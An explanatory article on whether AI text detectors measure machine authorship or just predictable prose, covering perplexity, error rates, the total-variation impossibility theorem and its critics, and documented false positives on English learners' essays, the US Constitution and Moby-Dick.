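# Do AI text detectors detect machine writing, or only dull writing?

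## What a detector does, and the two claims against it

An AI text detector is a program that gives a verdict or a score on whether a language model wrote a text. Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Teachers run detectors on essays, and some editors now run them on submissions, as NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes.

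Critics of detectors make two different claims. The impossibility claim is that nobody can reliably tell from a text alone whether a person or a machine wrote it. The dull-writing claim is that detectors pick up predictable, formulaic or unoriginal prose, whoever wrote it. People often make both claims at once, but the two are in tension. If machine prose is generally duller than human prose, then a text's dullness is some evidence of who wrote it.

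### From a text to a score

The user pastes in a text or uploads a file and soon sees an overall result, often with a line-by-line breakdown. The display resembles a plagiarism checker's, but the University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that the two tools do very different things. A plagiarism checker searches for earlier documents that share wording with the text. A detector has no such document to point to, so it must infer from the words alone whether a machine wrote them.

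The result a detector displays is based on a score. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a comparison of commercial detectors, represents the score as a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for texts more likely to be AI-generated. The score need not be a probability. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists several things that "98% AI-generated" could mean: the probability that AI wrote the essay, a percentile within some reference collection, the share of sentences that look AI-like, or a raw model output rescaled to resemble a percentage.

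Detectors arrive at the score in two main ways. Some compute a fixed statistic, usually from the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of the text. The best-known statistic is perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the words lower probabilities. The statistician Ambuj Tewari explains in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way...* (2025) that if a model gives an unusually high probability to an exact sequence of words, that model may well have produced it. The method works best when the examiner knows which model to suspect and can access its probabilities, but often neither is true for commercial models.

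A trained detector learns from examples instead. Its makers collect many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and a learning algorithm adjusts the detector until it separates the two groups, much as a spam filter learns from labelled email. The makers don't have to specify how the groups differ, so they may not know which features the detector relies on. Tewari notes that accuracy drops when a new text differs a good deal from the training examples. Every new language model makes those examples a little more out of date.

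*Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of non-native academic writing, divides 13 public detectors in roughly this way. Ten rely on word statistics or model probabilities, and three learned from labelled texts. Some detectors combine the two approaches, such as Ghostbuster, which the blogger Sean Goedecke describes in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*. Ghostbuster passes a document through several simple language models, records how well each predicted the words, and feeds those records to a trained classifier.

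A detector that computes only perplexity is designed to measure how predictable text is, so the dull-writing claim is close to true of it by definition. Whether the claim is true of trained detectors is an open question.

### Counting the errors

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text as AI. Two error rates then describe how it performs. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to label as AI. Schnell works through an imaginary detector for which both rates are 5%, in a population of 10,000 essays of which AI wrote 100:

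| | Human-written (9,900) | AI-written (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI | 495 | 95 |
| Not labelled as AI | 9,405 | 5 |

The false positive rate is 495 out of 9,900, and the false negative rate is 5 out of 100. Both are calculated down a column, from texts whose origin is already known. A teacher with a flagged essay has to read across the top row, where only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, about 16%, are AI-written. If AI had written half of the 10,000 essays, 95% of those flagged by the same detector would have been AI-written.

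Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer texts, both human and AI, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Jabarian and Imas treat the threshold as a policy choice, to be set higher where a false accusation does more harm and lower where a missed AI text does.

Both error rates change with the threshold, so researchers also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two AI texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two human texts score 0.7 and 0.2. The AI text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with an excellent AUROC will still wrongly flag many human texts as AI if its operator sets the threshold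 too low.

### The impossibility claim

Both complaints depend on how language models learn to write. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. A base model continues whatever text it receives in roughly the same style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. This stage aims to make answers helpful and safe, not more like human writing, and Goedecke suspects that it pushes all the leading models towards a similar tone, or "house style".

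The impossibility claim comes in three strengths, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

The bluntest claim against detectors is that text contains nothing they can use to identify machine writing. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* tells teachers that, as of mid-2024, no service had conclusively identified AI-generated content "at a rate better than random chance". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made the same claim in July 2023, as quoted in *AI writing detectors don't work*: "AI writing is undetectable and likely to remain so."

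OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave this view much of its authority. In January 2023 the company released its own detector, described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). OpenAI had trained a language model further on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic, and set the threshold to keep false positives low. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the detector caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy. That September the company answered the question "Do AI detectors work?" with "In short, no", as Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work* reported.

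The current answer in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* is milder: "In short, not in our experience." OpenAI now declines to comment on other developers' tools, though it still says in passing on the same page that detectors cannot accurately identify AI content.

The classifier performed poorly, but better than chance. It flagged 26% of AI writing and 9% of human writing, whereas a program that flagged texts at random would flag both at the same rate. The results show that this detector from early 2023 was too weak to use on students, but not that there was nothing to detect. For some texts, there is indeed nothing to detect. OpenAI gave the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

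A more careful version of the claim is that there is a signal, but it can never give certainty about one document. Goedecke argues that models learn from human text, so anything a model writes is the kind of thing a person could have written, and detectors can make useful "educated guesses" but cannot offer proof. Schnell uses Bayes' theorem to show that, if human authorship was possible to begin with, the probability that AI wrote a text reaches 1 only when the probability of a human producing it is zero. A text can be oddly polished, or far more likely to come from a machine, without meeting that condition. Nobody can seriously claim that a human had zero probability of producing a piece of ordinary prose, so this version is very hard to dispute. But it is a modest claim, because it would hold even for a detector that made one mistake in a million, and Schnell accepts that evidence short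 of certainty can still be powerful.

The remaining version is a forecast that whatever signal exists now will vanish as models improve. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, argues that training aims to bring a model's output ever closer to human text, so detection becomes "information-theoretically impossible" in the limit. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) makes the same prediction: "As models get better, statistical features of AI-generated text will decay." The best-known argument for it is a theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues, which the survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) restates. The theorem sets an upper limit on any detector's AUROC based on the total variation distance between human and machine text, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

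The forecast takes "better" to mean "closer to human text". That fairly describes what a base model learns to do, but people mostly read output from models that have since had post-training. Tewari makes a similar prediction without relying on that definition, arguing that detectors have to be publicly available to be useful, and that anyone who wants to evade them can then practise against them.

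Forensic linguists, who analyse disputed documents for courts, start from the opposite assumption. Mikros (2025) maintains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that language still reveals something about its producer, even if that producer is now often a chain of people and machines.

### The dull-writing claim

Teaching staff at Illinois State University also make the second complaint. They write that looking for averages is a bad way to find machines "precisely because we are often 'average' ourselves". In the essay *More Human Than Human*, a writer who keeps being accused of using AI goes through the published lists of giveaways and concludes that most are "just descriptions of bad writing". The academic paper *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) is more cautious, and hypothesizes that many detectors rely on the stylistic quirks of particular datasets rather than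 on stable signs of machine authorship. This is related to the second complaint but not identical to it, since those quirks need not be dull.

"Dull" can mean at least four things here, and a text may be dull in one sense and lively in another.

Dull writing can mean writing with predictable words, which perplexity measures. Illinois State University borrows an example in which "I'd like a cup of water" has low perplexity and "I'd like a cup of spiders" has very high perplexity. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database objected early on that people who write in common phrases also produce low-perplexity text.

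Dull writing can mean writing with a formulaic structure: sentences of even length, ideas in groups of three, questions answered at once. In fiction, 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* gives the example of tidy, single-track plots. Some detectors measure a part of this as "burstiness", the variation in sentence length and construction. Memos and policy documents have little of it, by convention. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns of false positives on human text of this sort, and OpenAI had similar worries about students whose writing was "particularly formulaic or concise".

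Recycled phrases are strings of words that earlier writers have already used. They overlap with predictable words but are not the same. A line copied from an obscure pamphlet is wholly recycled, yet a model that was not trained on the pamphlet will predict it poorly. And a sentence can be easy to predict word by word even if nobody has written it before.

A piece can also be dull because its ideas are unoriginal, which is probably what most readers mean by the word. The law firm Foley & Lardner lists "lack of creativity or originality" among the signs of AI text, alongside generic or repetitive writing. But the same idea can be worded in many ways, and a writer can state a new theorem in stock academic phrases or a platitude in very strange diction. Schnell points out that a document's ideas, structure and words may come from different contributors, with a person supplying the argument and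 a model the sentences, or the reverse. A detector receives only the words, so it can respond to unoriginal ideas only where they affect the wording.

Several writers conclude that readers should judge a text's quality, not its origin. Goedecke does not care whether a human wrote a blog post once its first sentence is recognisable as slop. *Slop detection, not AI detection*, by the developer of an editing tool, argues to editors that a piece "can be AI-generated and excellent", while a person can write one without having anything to say. After the newsletter platform Substack introduced the detector Pangram, Sam Rogers objected in Signals & Subtractions' *Writing Quality After AI* that "provenance and quality are two different variables".

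This is a view about what ought to matter, so even a perfect detector would not refute it. It also doesn't help a teacher who needs to know whether a student did the work. And it fits poorly with the dull-writing claim, because the more independent quality and origin are, the worse a detector that measured only quality would be at identifying machine writing.

### What the dull-writing claim predicts

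The dull-writing claim is about what causes a high score, so it has consequences that experiments can check.

If detectors detect only dull writing, their false positive rate should rise as human texts get duller. This should hold for trained detectors as well as for those that compute perplexity. A few mislabeled dull texts would prove little, since every detector makes some mistakes, so researchers need to compare the false positive rate among dull human texts with the rate among livelier ones.

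If detectors respond only to dull writing, machine text with unexpected words, irregular structure and fresh phrasing should get lower scores, and the false negative rate should rise. A detector that still catches such text must be responding to something other than dullness. The test depends on how original the text is, because a machine text with an eccentric vocabulary may still have a formulaic structure.

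If researchers match human and machine texts for dullness, a detector that measures only dullness should do no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. This is the most demanding of the three predictions, because a detector that uses dullness as one clue among several would not meet it. Such a detector would also flag some dull human prose and miss some original machine prose, but it would still do better than guessing on matched texts.

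Human and machine texts are hard to match for dullness, because texts with equal perplexity can still differ in structure or in the borrowed phrases they use. A difference that remains after matching therefore counts against the claim only in the senses of "dull" that the researchers controlled for. A defender of the claim can always switch to a sense that nobody has measured yet. But if "dull" comes to mean whatever machine prose has and human prose lacks, then detecting dullness is the same as detecting machine writing, and the claim is no longer an objection.

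## The proof that detection can fail, and what it assumes

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that applies to every detector, including those that nobody has built yet. Other people who call detection impossible often argue from examples. Language Log's *It's impossible to detect LLM-created text* (2023), for instance, cites false alarms on a blogger's own writing, and machine text that got past detectors after someone asked the model for more literary language. Such examples cannot show that a better detector would fail too. The proof is short and sound, but using it to make predictions about real language models requires an extra assumption, which is disputed.

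### A ceiling for every detector

A person has some probability of writing each possible text, and so does a language model. The total variation distance (TV) between these two probability distributions is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose only three texts exist. People write them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.3. TV is also the largest gap, over all groups of texts, between the model's probability of writing a text in the group and people's. Here the third text alone produces that gap, because the model writes it 50% of the time and people 20%.

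A detector with a fixed threshold flags a particular group of texts. Its true positive rate, the share of machine texts it flags, is the machine lottery's probability for that group, and its false positive rate is the human lottery's probability for the same group. These two probabilities differ by at most TV for any group, so the true positive rate cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. In the example, a detector that flags only the third text catches 50% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. If it also flags the second text, the rates rise to 80% and 50%, and the gap is still 30 points.

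The limit on AUROC follows from a graph. Plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve, inside a square with sides of length 1. The curve has to stay below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees to the top. That line cuts a triangle with an area of (1 − TV)²/2 off the corner of the square, which leaves

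AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Schnell gives the matching limit on mistakes. If human and machine texts are equally common, even the best detector misclassifies a fraction (1 − TV)/2 of them.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error rate | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

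At that distance, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 must miss almost half of the machine texts if it wrongly flags only 1% of human texts. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that TV must be at least 0.89 for a detector to catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

These figures are ceilings, and a real detector may fall well short of them. But no lower ceiling would hold in general, because for any distribution of human text, Sadasivan and colleagues can construct a hypothetical distribution of machine text on which some detector reaches the AUROC ceiling exactly.

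### What more text adds

The theorem does not give a value for TV, which depends on how much text the detector sees. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) base their reply on this dependence in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot. One post may reveal almost nothing, but an investigator can collect many. If the posts are independent samples from one source, the TV between human and machine collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. This holds however small the TV is for a single post, unless the two distributions are identical.

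The number of samples needed grows roughly as (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)), where TV is the distance for one sample and AUROC is the desired performance. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. The factor 1/TV² is 100 at a TV of 0.1 and 10,000 at a TV of 0.01.

A made-up example shows the effect on a single document. Suppose a marker word appears on average once per 100 words in human prose and twice per 100 words in machine prose. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. The detector uses only the count, and flags a text when that count is more probable for machine prose than for human prose.

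| Length | Flags a text from | True positive rate | False positive rate | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2 occurrences | 59.4% | 26.4% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 words | 15 occurrences | 89.5% | 8.3% | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The word is equally typical of machines in both texts, but the longer one provides more evidence. Ranking texts by how many times the word appears gives AUROCs of about 0.71 for the shorter length and 0.97 for the longer, a little below the ceilings.

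The calculation treats each word as an independent draw, but words in real text depend on one another. A writer may repeat a word because it is central to the topic, or avoid it because they have just used it. If the marker word always appeared in pairs, 1,000 words would provide only as much evidence as 500 do in the table. Sadasivan and colleagues object to the reply on these grounds, noting that the sentences of a document are often correlated. They add that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive sample sizes for dependent samples, so correlation doesn't defeat their argument, though it reduces the evidence in a text of a given length.

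Part of a machine text may also be human-like. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) includes a theorem about long texts of this kind. In its formula, a human-like share of α reduces the usable total variation distance from TV to (1 − α) × TV. A machine text that is half human-like must therefore be four times as long as one with no human-like part to give the same guarantee.

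The experiments behind the reply are less direct than the mathematics. In one, Chakraborty and colleagues used positive and negative film reviews as stand-ins for human and machine text. They estimated that no detector given one word at a time could exceed an AUROC of 0.585. Ordinary classifiers given whole paragraphs scored above 0.8 on reviews held back from training, and above 0.7 after some sentences were removed. Longer passages are clearly easier to classify, but the difference between positive and negative reviews can't be used to estimate the difference between human and machine prose. The team also ran real detectors on the output of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and concluded that detection improves with length there too.

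### No single distribution of human writing

The marker-word example treats all human writers as one person. Suppose instead that nine writers in ten use the word once per 100 words, while the tenth uses it twice, as the machine does. At 1,000 words TV is then 0.73 instead of 0.81, and no amount of text can raise it above 0.9. A detector that looks only at this word will flag the tenth writer as often as it flags the machine. With longer texts, it catches nearly all machine prose but also wrongly flags nearly everything the tenth writer produces.

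Schnell says that a longer text never harms the best possible detector, but that length alone does not guarantee an error rate near zero, because the error rate also depends on how human and machine texts differ. Schnell argues that human text itself varies: a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a paragraph produce text with different distributions. Machine text varies too, with the model, the prompt and any later editing. A detector for general use therefore has to separate two families of distributions, and success at separating one human distribution from one machine distribution is little evidence that it can separate another pair. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors distinguished essays for the Graduate Record Examination from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. They had built those detectors for that exam, and the result may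 not hold elsewhere.

Earlier theory ignored this variety. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, derived some of their limits by treating human language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics never change and that one sufficiently long sample reveals them all. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports the criticism that Sadasivan and colleagues also rely on an unrealistic "monolithic" human distribution. Their theorem still holds, because it applies to any two distributions, including the writing of one person or one group. But because human writing varies, there is a separate limit on detection for each population and each kind of machine text.

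Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same variety. A university usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so its detector has to be fair to all of them. Garland applies the TV inequality to each student separately. If 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of AI output, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must have an average false positive rate of at least 10% × (80% − 5%), or 7.5%. If the university allows a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI output is at a TV of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Both limits apply to any detector, and neither depends on language models improving.

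Garland presents the inputs as illustrations, since nobody has measured them. For one student to have a TV of 0.05, the student would have to produce nearly the full range of the model's essays, in nearly the same proportions. One person's habits are usually much narrower than that, even if the model could have written every one of the student's essays. The result is more useful when applied to groups. A group's average false positive rate is at least the detector's true positive rate minus the TV between the group's pooled writing and machine text. Pooled writing can be close to machine text even when some members write nothing like a machine.

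Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the diversity of human writers also helps detectors, because it makes it hard for a model to match the distribution of human writing exactly. Given enough text, a detector might be able to use any mismatch that remains.

### Is machine text converging on human text?

The theorem rules out reliable detection only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text becomes small. Sadasivan and colleagues state as an assumption that more advanced models come closer to the human text they mimic, and they concede that TV between real bodies of text is extremely difficult to estimate.

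The researchers support the assumption with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial sequences of three symbols, for which they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the original. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with WebText, a collection of web pages. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group, and estimated TV between the resulting sequences. The larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to WebText at every sequence length tested. Grouping words can hide real differences, so the true distances may be much larger than the estimates. A bigger limitation is that GPT-2 is a base model, trained for the kind of imitation that the assumption describes.

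Ganie reaches the same forecast through the mathematics of training. Training on human text reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. Pinsker's inequality limits TV to the square root of half that divergence, so if the divergence goes to zero, TV does too. But the divergence adds up over the words of a text. At 0.001 per word, a 20-word sentence has a divergence of 0.02, and TV can be at most 0.1. A 1,000-word essay has a divergence of 1, which raises the limit to 0.71, so the essay may still be detectable even though the model is almost perfect word by word.

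Ganie's equations also leave out post-training. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) points out that the impossibility argument assumes the model is meant to mimic a human population, such as Twitter users. An assistant has a different purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a model that helps people with moderate English skills write better. Its prose should differ from theirs, which makes it easier to detect.

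Studies of newer models do not show steady convergence either. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no systematic relationship between a model's size and how far its style diverged from human writing. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the oldest base model tested, OpenAI's davinci-002, reproduced human variation in style very well, including on one dimension where most other models failed. Post-training may be part of the reason. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that it usually widened the gap in predictability between human and machine text, although the four model pairs in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* showed no significant change in style. None of these studies measured TV itself, so they cannot establish that the distance is growing, but they do undermine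 the idea that better models automatically sound more human.

The assumption is more plausible when someone is trying to evade detection. The theorem covers a model that an adversary has trained to mimic a particular group of people. In their 2023 experiments, Sadasivan and colleagues also found that paraphrasing machine text could make detectors much less likely to catch it.

TV can also be large in a way that no practical detector can exploit. Language models choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, a model can therefore produce only certain exact texts, and a person is extraordinarily unlikely to write one of them. By this argument, TV is almost 1 and the theorem's ceiling rules out nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could not identify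 those texts in a feasible amount of computing time without knowing the seed. They prove a version of the theorem for detectors with realistic computing limits, in which the pseudorandom numbers make a negligible difference.

### How much of the impossibility claim survives

The theorem does not support the strongest version of the claim, that text contains no usable signal, and its inequality provides a way to refute it. The gap between a detector's true and false positive rates cannot exceed TV, so any gap a detector achieves sets a minimum for TV on the kind of text tested. For example, the 26% and 9% rates of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier imply a TV of at least about 0.17, allowing for sampling error. Garland gives the equivalent rule for a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts: a detector with 90% accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.8. A detector's poor result does not show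 that TV is low, because a better detector might separate the same texts.

The mathematics fully supports the more careful claim that a text alone cannot give certainty about its source. Perfect detection requires a total variation distance (TV) of 1, which means that people and the model could never produce the same text. But a person could always have written a given piece of ordinary prose.

The forecast that detection will stop working has only conditional support. If machine text comes to match the writing of some population, the best possible detector for that population, given texts of a fixed length, will get closer to random guessing. The theorem does not establish that machine text will come to match human writing, which depends on what developers train their models to do and how hard users try to disguise the results. *Decoding the AI Pen* describes the theorem as "a discovery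 of impossibility", but Sadasivan and colleagues call their argument a "hardness result", which is closer to what they proved.

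## Human texts wrongly flagged: exam essays by English learners and the US Constitution

The best evidence that AI text detectors detect only dull writing dates from 2023, when popular detectors flagged English learners' exam essays and part of the US Constitution as AI-written. Several early detectors relied, directly or indirectly, on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Both sets of errors can be explained largely by the low perplexity of the texts.

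### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of T words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(word | all earlier words) ),

where the sum runs over every word in the text. The same result comes from multiplying the probabilities together, taking the T-th root of the product, and dividing 1 by that root. (In practice models use tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Here are two five-word sentences with invented probabilities:

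| Predictable sentence | Probability | Unpredictable sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.2 | We | 0.2 |
| waited | 0.1 | buttered | 0.0005 |
| for | 0.5 | the | 0.5 |
| the | 0.5 | quiet | 0.002 |
| bus | 0.2 | bus | 0.001 |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **Perplexity** | **100** |

The word probabilities in the predictable sentence multiply to 0.001. The fifth root of that is about 0.25, and the perplexity is its inverse, about 4, the same as if every word were one of four equally likely options. In the other sentence, the product is one in ten billion, the fifth root is 0.01, and the perplexity is 100.

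Perplexity helps separate human from machine text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, matched for length. Measured with the smallest version of GPT-2, the median perplexity was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. Ranking the answers by perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.91. But most of the questions came from a Reddit forum, where people write informally. The perplexity of more cautious human writing may be much closer to ChatGPT's median.

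A text's perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. The same human answers had a median perplexity of 26 under GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, so a threshold that works for one model can be badly wrong for another.

Burstiness is how much surprise varies across a text. Baidya and colleagues compute the perplexity of each sentence, then divide the standard deviation of those values by their mean. A text whose sentences have perplexities of 18, 20 and 22 has a burstiness of about 0.08, while one with perplexities of 5, 15 and 40 has the same mean but a burstiness of about 0.74. Machine text tends to be evenly predictable, so the first text looks more like a machine's. Burstiness was among the most useful of more than 60 features in one of the team's trained detectors. Other researchers use the word for variation in sentence length, which is easier to compute but is a different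 property.

### The exam essays

In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). The essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

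The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, according to the journal version of the study, and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

This comparison alone could not show what the detectors were responding to, because the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as native language. Liang and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The essays' perplexity rose, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

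The fall in the error rate is more revealing than the original rate. The essays' authors and topics had not changed, so neither can explain it. ChatGPT had supplied some of the words, so a detector that responded to machine involvement should have flagged more essays.

The team also ran the experiment in reverse, asking ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%. ChatGPT's rewriting alone can't explain the rise, because ChatGPT also rewrote the essays in the other experiment, where the share flagged fell. The detectors were responding to predictable wording, or to something that changed along with it. The experiments can't separate the two, because asking ChatGPT for better vocabulary may also have led it to change grammar and sentence structure.

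Word choice also affected whether the detectors caught machine text. They caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT redrafted the essays in "literary language". These detectors flagged predictable human prose and missed most of the machine prose with more unusual words, which is consistent with the claim that they detect dull writing.

Good work can have predictable wording. Liang and colleagues also measured the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a major machine learning conference and submitted before ChatGPT was released. Abstracts by authors based in non-native English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, even after they adjusted for the papers' review ratings.

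The researchers noted that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already old, so the results do not establish error rates for current products. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review concerned with medical students, found a similar gap across six experiments, with median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers. Those medians also describe only the detectors used in the six experiments.

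Janelle Shane, who writes about AI, concluded from the study that students who used AI to reword their essays were less likely to be flagged than students who never used it (Fortune, 2023). *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment by Wang and colleagues with the opposite result. The detectors in that experiment classified 97% to 100% of the original human-written letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished the prose. Those detectors did respond to ChatGPT's involvement, or at least to the style it introduced.

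### Why the Constitution looks predictable

A screenshot that spread in April 2023 showed that GPTZero had labeled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". The detector ZeroGPT also flagged it, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Reason AI Detection Software Thinks US Constitution Was Written By AI* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica article.

The Constitution is probably flagged because language models have memorised it. It appears on many web pages, so its sentences recur often in training data. After "in Order to form a more", a model will give "perfect" a probability close to 1. If the probabilities in a passage have a geometric mean of 0.9, its perplexity is about 1.1, well below that of the sentence about waiting for a bus.

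The Constitution's preamble is a single 52-word sentence in eighteenth-century diction, and few readers would find it predictable if they did not already know it. The Constitution is therefore a poor example of dull writing, though it does show how perplexity can mislead. Testing an obscure legal document from the 1780s could help show whether memorisation or style caused the flags, because it would have a similar style but models would not have memorised it. If memorisation was the cause, the obscure document should have higher perplexity and be less likely to be flagged.

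### What Binoculars corrects

Perplexity can also make machine writing look human. A machine-written story may contain many surprising words because the user asked for a bizarre subject. Binoculars, a detector that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to correct for this by comparing how surprising a text is with how surprising one would expect it to be given its context.

Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's next-word predictions would be, on average, to the other model. At each point in the text, this calculation depends on the words so far but not on the word the author chose next. Binoculars treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing because it means the author's words were more predictable than the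 context required.

For example, suppose a human text on an ordinary subject and a machine text on a strange subject both have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity alone could not separate them, but the ratio can, because the human text has a cross-perplexity of 20 and the machine text has one of 55. The natural logarithms of 20 and 55 are about 3 and 4, so the ratio is 3/3, or 1, for the human text and 3/4, or 0.75, for the machine text.

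The correction does not solve the problem of memorised text. Suppose both models give each correct next word of a famous passage a probability of 0.98, and divide the other 2% equally among 20 alternatives. The average surprise of the actual words is −log 0.98, or about 0.02. The expected surprise is about 0.16, because it includes the small chance of each very surprising alternative. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 0.13, far lower than for the machine text in the previous example. The ratio is lower because every word in the passage is the most likely one, while text sampled from a model's predictions would sometimes include less likely words.

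A person who writes in very predictable words can also get a low ratio. Dividing by cross-perplexity removes the effect of an unusual or formulaic context, but you can't tell from the ratio why an author kept choosing the likeliest word.

### *Moby-Dick* and trained detectors

According to Brinsa's *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (2026), GPTZero replaced its perplexity and burstiness scores with a trained detector in autumn 2023. The explanation for why detectors flagged the Constitution may therefore not apply to newer ones, even when they make a similar mistake.

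Brinsa, a consultant, reports that Pangram, a trained detector, wrongly flagged parts of *Moby-Dick*. Brinsa could not submit the whole novel at once, so he or she divided it into blocks, tested each one and added up the results, for a total of 44% AI. Brinsa warns that this figure depends on the size and boundaries of the blocks and on how the results were combined. Anyone checking it would need the edition, the blocks and the flagged passages. The total doesn't show whether the flagged passages came from Melville's narrative, the long series of quotations that opens the book, or an editor's additions.

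Memorisation is a weak explanation for why a trained detector flags a human text. As Brinsa points out, if *Moby-Dick* was among the training examples, it would have been labelled "human", so the detector should have become better at recognising it as human. Memorisation might still cause false flags indirectly, because trained detectors are often built on language models, and such a detector might learn to treat very familiar wording as a sign of AI. But the famous human texts among its training examples would make it less likely to learn this.

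Brinsa also tested a new, unpublished passage about something that does not exist, with Grammarly used only for typos and punctuation. Pangram scored it as 100% AI. Memorisation cannot explain that result, but it is only one passage, and the only evidence of how it was written is Brinsa's own account.

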